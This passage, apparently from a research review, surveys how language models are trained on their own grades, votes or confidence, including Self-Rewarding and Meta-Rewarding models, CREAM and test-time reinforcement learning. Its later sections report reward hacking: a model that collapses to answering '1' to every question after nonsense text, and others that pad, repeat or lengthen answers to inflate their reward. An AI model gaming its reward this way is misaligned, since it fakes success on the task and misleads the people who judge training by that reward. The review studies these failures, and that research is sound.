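A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps explain why the gains were so small. They replaced the wrong answers with less plausible ones. On TriviaQA, they used correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models then chose much better. They could reject absurd answers but had trouble with the kind of mistakes they make themselves, which a self-judging loop has to catch.

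Jiang and colleagues do not think their result undermines Yuan and colleagues' method, because putting a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer in the right order is easier than finding the best of several similar ones. But they suggest that weak judging may be why the gains from self-rewarding shrink after a few rounds.

### Newer models that check their work as they write

The models in both studies are now old. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with up to 72 billion weights on nine benchmarks. Some were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They measured the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

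Because this measure pools all the questions, a judge can score well by accepting more answers to easy questions, even if it can't tell good answers to the same question from bad ones. Lu and colleagues therefore compared it with a practical test, in which one model kept answering a question until another accepted the answer, up to ten attempts. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, the measure predicted the actual gains well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

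Older model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from judging their own answers. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models were among the best at solving the problems but gained almost nothing. Their judgements were more useful on answers from other families than on their own. The growth that Song and colleagues saw in older base models therefore did not appear in these reasoning models.

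Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, it will find few more when it looks again.

That explanation is plausible, but counting phrases cannot confirm it. A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training suggests another possible cause. The training made the models better at solving problems, by 35 points on average for Qwen3, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A growing preference for their own way of reasoning could therefore also reduce the gap. In either case, a self-rewarding loop that starts from such a model has less to gain from its judgements, at least on questions with definite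 answers, the only kind Lu and colleagues tested.

Much less is known about open-ended writing, where written grades would be most useful. Of these studies, only Jiang and colleagues measured it. Their best result on MT-Bench was a rise from 8.60 to 8.79 out of 10, which was not significant, and GPT-4 gave the grades rather than people.

### Which tasks are easier to judge than to solve

Judging has the clearest advantage when an answer consists of steps or has to satisfy explicit constraints. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a proof to a path through a network in which each link is a valid inference. A model has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion to write the proof, but only has to confirm that each link is sound to check it.

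Lu and colleagues found a matching pattern, with larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Solving these puzzles can take a long search, but checking a solution takes a single pass through the rules. Gains were smaller for matrix multiplication, where checking a result usually means repeating the calculation, and for tests of scientific, social and everyday knowledge. Even on the tasks with larger gains, models gained little from judging their own answers.

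A task can also be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A solution is valid if it keeps the given numbers and if every row, column and quadrant contains the numbers 1 to 4. Most models gained nothing from judging their own solutions. Llama-3 70B solved 1.6% of the puzzles, but only about 0.8% of the solutions it accepted were right, so selecting solutions by its own judgement lowered accuracy.

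The few models that could check Sudoku solutions gained far more than they did on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B and from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1 70B. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw many examples of mathematics being checked during pretraining, but very few of Sudoku. If so, a model needs some practice at checking before it can benefit from a task that is easy to check.

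*Variation in Verification* found that, within a task, judges recognise right answers more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers has no consistent relation to difficulty. On hard problems, a judge may therefore reject many of the rare right answers, which are the most important ones to keep for training.

### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Song and colleagues expected no gap between judging and answering on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know an answer has no independent way to check it. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and judging changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 points. No model gained as much as one point, and some lost up to two. The test used only multiple-choice judging, which had been the less stable method on GSM8K.

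In May 2026, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre challenged the idea that models are no better at judging factual answers than at producing them, in *The Future of Facts*. To control what each model had learned, they invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion weights, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept it when it was offered, and reject a wrong one.

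The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a time, they judged proposed answers well above chance but almost never gave the right answer themselves. More training closed this gap in most cases. The gap reopened when Davidson and colleagues trained the models on unrelated facts, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

In a third experiment, they changed the answer for each fact and continued training the models on the new version. The models began to produce the new answers, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old and new answers. None of the training sentences stated that the old answers were now wrong.

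The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could generally recall and recognise recent, widely reported facts. For older or more obscure ones, they often recognised a right answer they could not recall, and for the oldest lottery draws they could do neither. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT 5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and judged 73% of the proposed answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to recall.

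These percentages overstate the advantage of judging. Guessing would give about 50% on the judging test and close to nothing on recall, so 73% and 45% can't be compared directly. The wrong answers in the judging test also did not come from the model. For basketball, the researchers made them by changing the true scores by up to ten points. On games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores, accepted 80% of the true scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If it could reject its own mistakes equally well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, up from 50% without filtering. But a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rated as likely, so they may be much harder for it to reject.

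Davidson and colleagues found some support for this worry when they asked models whether a particular song held a particular position in the US charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong answer close to the truth, a song that had held that position a week earlier or later, than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

This may also explain the disagreement about Natural Questions, where the judge had to assess the model's own answers. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the questions concern well-known facts, which models can now recall as well as they can recognise them. That fits poorly with the models' scores of between 6% and 46% on these questions, unless they could recognise almost none of the facts they failed to recall.

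Even if a model can recognise correct facts better than it can produce them, this would be of limited use in a self-judging loop, because the advantage is greatest on questions where the model almost never produces a right answer to reward.

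## Training runs in which the model grades its answers in words

Most models are only slightly better at judging answers than at writing them, but even a slight advantage could improve a model over several rounds of training if its judging improved along with its answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this idea in January 2024, and most later work on written grades builds on their experiment.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models, step by step

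Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a base model, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of requests with several human answers to each, ranked by people. The first set contained 3,200 requests, each with its top-ranked answer. The second contained 1,630 examples of grading. Because people had only ranked the answers, the researchers made these examples by training a copy of the model on the first set and having it write a justification and a grade for each answer. They kept the examples whose grades matched the human ranking. They then fine-tuned the base model on both sets to produce M1, the first model in the series.

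In each round, the current model wrote four answers to every new request and graded each answer three times. Each grade was out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the average of an answer's three grades was its reward. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair for DPO, unless the averages were equal. Training M1 on its 3,964 pairs produced M2, and training M2 on its 6,942 pairs produced M3.

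The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. ARC-Challenge, in the last row of the table, is a multiple-choice science test.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
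| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

The win rate doubled, and the second round helped about as much as the first. On 256 other requests, GPT-4 preferred M3's answer 48% of the time and M2's 12.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written each answer, and each later model did better against the baseline than the one before.

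Training on pairs of better and worse answers worked better than training on good answers alone. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the judge had given full marks, the resulting model was no better than one trained only on the human answers. This may be because imitating accepted answers gains little when they are only slightly better than the others, whereas DPO can keep pushing the policy toward what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one.

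Most of the judge's skill came from people. The model agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs without the grading examples and 78.7% with them. The two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points. The test covered about 190 requests and roughly 500 pairs of answers, so much of the 3-point rise could be due to chance. People also wrote all the answers in the test, whereas self-rewarding depends on how well the judge grades the model's own answers.

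The grading prompt affected agreement much more than the training rounds did. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, another five-point prompt, which describes each grade as a separate category, produced agreement on only 26.6% of pairs.

Answer length is the main reason to doubt the win rates. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues say length may have contributed to the gains, but they did not adjust the win rates for it.

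As the win rate rose, accuracy on questions with definite answers fell slightly, though it stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues expected little improvement on these questions because the training requests did not resemble them. Even on AlpacaEval, the model did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

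### What the loop still took from outside

A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new requests. Meta had trained it on more than a million human annotations. Using it was probably convenient but not necessary, since M1, M2 and M3 all wrote usable requests in a small trial.

Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, decided when each round of training should stop. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared the new checkpoint's answers to 253 requests with the previous checkpoint's answers. This gave the policy little outside information, because one pass through the first round's pairs takes only about 250 steps. But if the answers had started to get worse halfway through a round, Claude 2 could have caught the decline and the researchers could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint. The experiment therefore can't show whether the loop would have remained stable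 without supervision.

GPT-4 did most of the scoring. The tests thus mainly measured whether the model's answers had moved towards what another language model prefers.

### A third role that compares judgements

This loop did not train the judge directly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues blamed this for the rapid saturation of self-rewarding and added a third role, the meta-judge. As meta-judge, the same model reads two of its own judgements of an answer and picks the more accurate one.

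The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. It was first fine-tuned on the grading examples from the earlier study. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and judged every answer 11 times. The average grades determined which answers formed a DPO pair, much as in the earlier study.

To train the judge, Wu and colleagues took, for each request, the answer whose grades varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. They then gave each judgement a rating, choosing ratings whose differences best matched the wins and losses under the logistic formula that developers also use to fit reward models. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings formed a second kind of DPO pair, so the model learned to judge as well as to answer.

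They also changed how they paired answers, to stop the answers from growing longer. They treated answers with grades near the top as equally good and chose the shortest, and treated those near the bottom as equally bad and rejected the longest, instead of always pairing the best-graded answer with the worst. A setting, ρ, determines how wide these two bands are. If the grades for a request run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the top band runs from 4.2 to 5 and the bottom band from 3 to 3.8. A concise answer graded 4.2 is then chosen over a long one graded 5.

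The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The comparison run used the same loop and the same kind of length control but no meta-judge.

| Stage | With meta-judge (%) | Without meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the grading examples | 25.47 | 25.47 |
| Round 1 | 27.85 | 26.93 |
| Round 2 | 32.66 | 30.38 |
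| Round 3 | 35.45 | 34.87 |
| Round 4 | 39.44 | 35.49 |

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9%. Answers stayed close to 2,000 characters in both runs, so longer answers cannot explain these gains. The gains are therefore better evidence for self-rewarding than the original win rates, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

The evidence for the meta-judge is weaker. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, yet the run with the meta-judge was just 0.6 points ahead after round 3. Most of its final lead appeared in round 4, when both runs trained on answers alone. Chance can shift a win rate measured on 805 requests by a point or two. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

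Wu and colleagues also tuned the length control separately for each run. In the last round, they set ρ to 0.4 for the run with the meta-judge and 0.1 for the run without it. This probably made little difference, since the run without the meta-judge still reached only 35.8% when they raised its ρ to 0.3.

### Grades that drift upwards

Training quickly made the meta-judge less reliable. It chose the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round. In the second, it did so 98% of the time, almost regardless of the judgements' content. When two judgements gave the same grade, how often it chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues write that this bias towards the first position hindered further improvement in the third round, when they stopped training the judge.

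Each preference for a higher grade became a training example that taught the judge to be more generous. To measure the effect, the researchers had successive versions of the judge grade answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Since the model that wrote the answers had not changed, the rise was entirely due to reward drift, not better answers.

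When a judge becomes more generous, its grades bunch together at the top because the scale ends at 5. An equal rise in all grades would do no harm, since DPO uses only their order. Suppose that a judge gives a good answer a 5 in 60% of its judgements and a slightly worse answer a 5 in 40%, and otherwise gives a 4. The averages are 4.6 and 4.4. If training multiplies the odds of a 5 by ten for both answers, the averages become 4.94 and 4.87. The difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07. If each answer's score is the average of 11 judgements, changing one grade by one point would move the score by more than that. In about one case in ten, both answers would get a 5 from all 11 judgements, and the pair would be useless for training because the scores are tied.

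The real judge partly avoided this crowding by giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though the prompt awards whole points. Wu and colleagues still list crowding as a limitation because it made the remaining differences between answers hard to detect.

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% for the original model to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge became less suited to judging human-written answers as it trained on the model's own.

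The judge picked the best and worst of seven of the model's own answers, and GPT-4 checked the order. GPT-4 agreed 55.8% of the time for the original model and 64.5% after four rounds with a meta-judge. Agreement reached 64.4% in the run without a meta-judge, so this test does not suggest that a better judge caused the meta-judge run's final lead on AlpacaEval.

Few researchers have taken the idea further. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, still described research on it as sparse.

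### Self-rewarding on smaller models

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the original method without length control, and the gains came mostly from longer answers. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B. Over three rounds, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, a slightly larger increase than Yuan and colleagues had found, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

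The original figures for Llama 2 70B probably overstate the improvement, because win rates there also rose as answers quickly got longer. The overstatement may be smaller, though, since a larger model may be a better judge.

Zhou and colleagues found that their models judged answers poorly. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the written grades of Mistral-7B-Instruct were right about 60% of the time. Those of a second model, which they had fine-tuned from the Mistral-7B base model, were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The second model's length-controlled win rate was 10.7% both before and after three rounds of training.

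A model trained with DPO can also be used to score answers without a grading prompt. The score is the quantity a in the DPO formula, which measures how much training has raised an answer's probability. Zhou and colleagues compared these implicit scores with the written grades and found that they disagreed on about half of all pairs, as two unrelated judges would.

They therefore trained the two kinds of judgement to agree, and trained the policy only on pairs where both judgements agreed. They also averaged over several grading prompts and added a length penalty. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% for the weaker model and from 22.1% to 35.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Leaving out any one component in the last round lowered the win rate by 1 to 2.5 points, so no single component explains the improvement.

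On RewardBench, preferences on which the model's two kinds of judgement agreed were more accurate than those from either kind alone, so requiring agreement filtered out some mistakes. Two judgements from the same model can still agree because they share an error.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) checked the model's judgements against those of an earlier version of itself. With Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion weights, they found that written grades made performance worse from the first round. They therefore switched to implicit scores, which makes their method a form of confidence reward. They measured success on five tests with known answers, including GSM8K and ARC, so neither length nor GPT-4's preferences could distort the results.

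Without any safeguard, Llama-2's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while Llama-3's barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.7%. The judge was also unstable. When successive versions of Llama-3 ranked the same five answers, they agreed on the order of only 39% of pairs after the first round of preference training.

CREAM uses this agreement rate, C, to decide how firmly to trust the judge. For each pair, the loss is

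C × (DPO loss for the pair) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for the same pair reversed).

If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the higher-ranked answer grows. If C is 0.73, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring that answer is 73%, and a stronger preference increases the loss. The method therefore prevents an inconsistent judge from training the policy to prefer one answer very strongly.

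With this change, accuracy after two rounds was 83.4% for Llama-3 and 50.5% for Llama-2. Wang and colleagues also continued training for more rounds, up to a sixth model, and report that the safeguard still helped prevent decline.

Consistency over time protects only against errors that change from round to round. A judge that makes the same mistake in every round has a C of 1, and CREAM would treat its judgements as fully reliable. This may be why the method prevented Llama-2's decline but brought little improvement. An external reward model that used the correct answers to the test tasks' training questions raised Llama-2 to 59.4%.

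*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares training on a model's own grades with training on a stronger judge's grades, using random scores as a control. It uses questions on which correctness no longer separates the model's answers, so training needs some other signal of quality. With DPO, the model's own grades raised accuracy by 1.5 points, the stronger judge's grades raised it by 7.7 points, and random scores lowered it by 0.1. On GSM8K, the model's ranking of its own answers tended to run opposite to the stronger judge's, with a correlation of −0.2. Such errors did more harm to a method that learned from the full ranking than to DPO, which uses only the best and worst answers.

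### Grading each step instead of the whole answer

Self-rewarding had done little to improve models' mathematics, perhaps because a single grade doesn't show where a long solution goes wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge one step at a time. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o's comparisons of single steps agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, while its grades for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time.

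Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B with a loop that builds a solution one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins is added to the solution and forms a DPO pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all candidates tie, the model goes back one step. The training ran for three rounds, with between 400 and 1,200 problems per round.

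The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The starting models had already learned from example solutions and judgements.

| Model and method | Start (%) | After three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, grades for whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, comparisons of steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, grades for whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, comparisons of steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

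Comparing steps worked better than grading whole answers for both model sizes, but a few problems have a large effect on the averages. Each benchmark counts equally, and two of the six, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, appear to have only 30 and 40 problems. The 72B model's average rose by 4.7 points, of which 3.75 came from eight more correct answers on these two contests. It gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on each of the other four benchmarks. The 7B results are more convincing because accuracy on MATH, a much larger test, rose by 3.8 points with step comparisons and 1.2 points with whole-answer grades.

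The 72B model's results also bear on whether a policy can outgrow its starting judge. Before the loop, the model averaged 58.2% when it used its own judgement to choose among six candidates at every step. After three rounds, it averaged 60.6% without choosing among candidates. But the two small contests again account for most of the difference, and on GSM8K and MATH the starting model with its judge still scored higher.

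The judge did not improve during the loop. On 500 test comparisons, the 7B model's accuracy fell slightly from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the 72B model's was 95.6% at the start and end. Before training on the example judgements, the models had scored 57.2% and 73.4%. As with Llama 2 70B, nearly all of the judge's skill came from the initial examples.

To make those examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of correctness labels for individual steps, and used it to find better and worse steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept those that matched the separate model's preferences. The loop could therefore use judgement that the Qwen models had not developed themselves.

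On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became almost 60% longer. The judge may have favoured longer steps, much as judges of whole answers favour longer answers, but total length hardly changed because the solutions had fewer steps.

### Has any of these loops passed the human-label ceiling?

Neither of the first two studies compared self-rewarding with ordinary preference training on the same human preferences. Yuan and colleagues compared M3 with a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 human answers. That model did not use the human rankings that had trained M1's judge, so beating it does not show that self-rewarding makes better use of human preferences.

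Llama 2-Chat 70B is a rough substitute, which Meta trained from the same base model with far more human data. It won 13.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while M3 won 20.4%. These win rates would put M3 above a ceiling set by a million annotations, but they are not adjusted for response length, and Meta also trained Llama 2-Chat for safety, which AlpacaEval does not measure.

Wu and colleagues compared their result with SPPO, a similar loop that starts from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct but takes its rewards from an external model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 preferences. SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8%, against 39.4% with the meta-judge. This difference is too small to rank the two methods. Still, it is impressive that a model with 8 billion weights did about as well by judging itself as it did with an external reward model, though its earlier training had already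 included human feedback.

External reward models vary in quality, so matching one of them does not show that self-judging works as well as possible. Wu and colleagues also tried Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size of their policy. After one round, training with Starling gave a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging, perhaps because Starling favoured long answers.

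On smaller models, plain self-rewarding usually did worse than an outside judge. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the weaker Mistral model scored 15.9% when trained with a frozen external reward model and 10.7% when trained on its own written grades. Their own method scored 24.9%, but it also updated its preferences throughout each round and penalised length, so the comparison does not isolate the source of the reward. The external model was also trained on different human labels, so its result does not show how useful the available labels were.

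A proper test would start three runs from M1 with the same requests, number of training pairs and length control. The first would update the judge along with the policy, as Yuan and colleagues did. The second would keep M1's judge frozen, to measure what updating the judge adds. The third would use a frozen reward model fitted to the same human rankings used to train M1's judge. Self-rewarding would pass the human-label ceiling only if it beat this third run.

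People from outside the team would then have to compare the answers without knowing which run had produced them. Fifty requests would not be enough, since chance can easily shift a win rate by 7 points in a sample of that size. The answers would also need to be similar in length, because M3's were so much longer than M1's that raters who knew the project could often have guessed which model had written them.

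## Reinforcement learning with the model's agreement or confidence as the reward

Most experiments with agreement and confidence rewards use mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong, so researchers can compare the reward a model gives itself with the reward it should have received. This comparison is harder for essays, because people can disagree about whether one deserves a 4 or a 5.

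### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question 16 times. Six answers end in 24, four end in 30, and the other six end in six different numbers. The program takes 24, the most common result, as the label and gives those six answers a reward of 1 and the other ten a reward of 0. GRPO converts these rewards to scores of about +1.29 and −0.77, and the update makes 24 more likely.

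If the right answer is 30, this update is a mistake, but the six stray answers still get the correct reward of 0 because they are wrong too. For this reason, He and colleagues track both label accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority answer is right, and reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match ground truth. In this example, label accuracy is zero and reward accuracy is 6 out of 16, or 38%. If all 16 answers had been 24, reward accuracy would also have been zero.

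A confidence reward needs no label. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, self-certainty is

−log V − (1/(nV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log pₜ(v),

where pₜ(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at position t. The distance from an even spread is measured here by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. If the model moves to 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the score rises to 3.80, although the model was already nearly certain. Much of the reward therefore depends on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The score also doesn't depend on which token the model wrote, so an unlikely answer can score as well as a likely one.

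### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues used the voting reward to train a model on test questions without their answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school contest. The model's developers had already trained it on a trillion extra tokens of mathematics. Its accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, a gain of about eight problems. Training on the same problems with the correct answers gave a similar result.

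He and colleagues, whose team shares members with Zuo's, later checked how well the starting models could have performed by voting alone.

| Model | Initial majority accuracy, 32 votes (%) | Initial majority accuracy, 1,024 votes (%) | Single-answer accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 68.1 |

Extra votes made almost no difference, so the starting models could not have matched the trained ones by voting more.

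He and colleagues say these figures come from AIME 2024, but 68.1% is far above the 40.2% that Zuo and colleagues reported for the same model and method on that test. The figures may come from a different benchmark, and the comparison is valid only if they all come from the same one.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested whether the gains carry over to new questions. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, bases the reward on the majority vote of 32 answers per question. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from earlier AIME contests, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC contest, and repeated each run with ground truth as the reward.

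At its best, training on votes roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy for all three sets. For MATH and the earlier AIME problems, it did about as well as training on ground truth. For DAPO, the two performed similarly at first, but training on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the ground-truth run's final accuracy.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on unlabelled test questions and found that its majority-vote accuracy improved only slightly. This suggests that much of the gain in single-answer accuracy comes from the model learning to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by majority vote. The small improvement fits poorly with the 17-point lead over voting in the table above.

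### What changes on individual questions

To see where the gains come from, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward on 25 MATH questions, one question at a time. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

Voting had the same effect in a smaller test on four questions. The majority answer to each question began with between 7% and 15% of the votes and had more than 98% after 50 steps, and none was replaced by another answer. So the convergence proof describes training on a single question quite well.

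Training on one question can also change the answer to another. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six questions for which the confidence reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two other questions went from wrong to right. However, these were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers already knew that a little more confidence would correct them. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but does not measure how often.

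*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during training on majority votes and found a less favourable balance of these changes. Most of the gain came from problems that the model could already solve and now solved more reliably. Problems that went from right to wrong outnumbered those the model learned to solve, and the damage was permanent once the vote had settled on a wrong answer. Average accuracy can still rise, because greater reliability on the easier problems outweighs the losses.

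### What collapse looks like

When Shafayat and colleagues continued training on DAPO after the peak, the voting reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on all three tests collapsed. At the same moment, the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model rose sharply. The run trained with ground-truth rewards kept improving.

After 1,200 steps, the model gave the final answer 1 to every question, along with a few random words or symbols. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The right answer is 8, but the model replied only with the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

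When agreement is the reward, a model can earn a perfect reward by answering "0" to every problem. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the text before it can turn into nonsense without lowering the reward. Developers can detect this collapse without ground truth by watching for agreement and KL divergence to jump at the same time.

Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed when trained for more than two passes through the MATH problems.

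### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues tested whether changing the reward or the training settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO using five different rewards, usually with eight answers per question. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature (how random the answers are), the number of answers per question, the penalty for drift, and the number of questions per update.

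When majority voting supplied the reward, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a run rewarded using ground-truth answers, then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination of reward and settings. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
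|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline, with little gain beforehand |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, averaged over the answer | Repetition |
| Low token entropy | Little spread at each token, averaged over the answer | Repetition |

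The last three failures follow from the formulas. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every token, so training on it as a reward teaches the model to skip the reasoning. For example, a five-token guess with a probability of 0.85 per token scores 0.44, while a careful 100-token solution at 0.99 per token scores 0.37.

Averaging entropy over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. If a 50-token solution has an average entropy of 0.8, adding 150 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.02 lowers the overall average to about 0.2. The reward improves greatly, although the solution is the same.

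He et al. describe a rise followed by a fall as universal, but self-certainty is a partial exception in their results. It stayed stable regardless of the number of answers per question, but accuracy hardly improved. This matters for INTUITOR, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* built on self-certainty, because a reward that avoids collapse is of little use if the model hardly improves.

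### What determines when a run collapses

He and colleagues conclude that the starting model, not the training settings, determines when collapse happens. Their results show that both matter.

Training with majority voting as the reward collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted for the whole pass through the data. A larger vote should be more reliable, but He et al. suggest that it also strengthens the push towards the majority answer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

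The number of questions per update had the largest effect. Each step normally collected answers to 64 questions and used them all in one update. When the researchers made a separate update for each question, the model collapsed within 20 steps. They blame outdated rewards, because the model changes after each update while the remaining rewards are still based on its earlier answers. But 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates, about as many as the most stable run made before it collapsed, so the model may have gone through the same amount of training in fewer steps.

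With the same settings, some models failed much sooner than others. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked-out reasoning, kept a reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Larger size did not improve stability, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

He et al. turned these differences into a test for choosing a model. They define the collapse step as the point in training when reward accuracy falls below 1%, meaning that nearly all the model's answers agree and are wrong. For seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, they compared the collapse step with each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after ordinary training on ground truth. Models that collapsed later generally improved more. The collapse step predicted improvement better than the gap between coverage with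 256 answers and single-answer accuracy, and finding it took less than a fifth of the tokens used in ground-truth training.

There are only seven models, and their collapse steps form two clusters, one between 14 and 22 and the other between 112 and 195. A strong correlation may therefore reflect little more than one group of models training better than the other. Reward accuracy can only be calculated by comparing the rewards with correct answers, although He and colleagues say that the test requires no ground truth. Developers without correct answers would need another sign of collapse, such as the jump in agreement.

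### Why small sets of questions are safer

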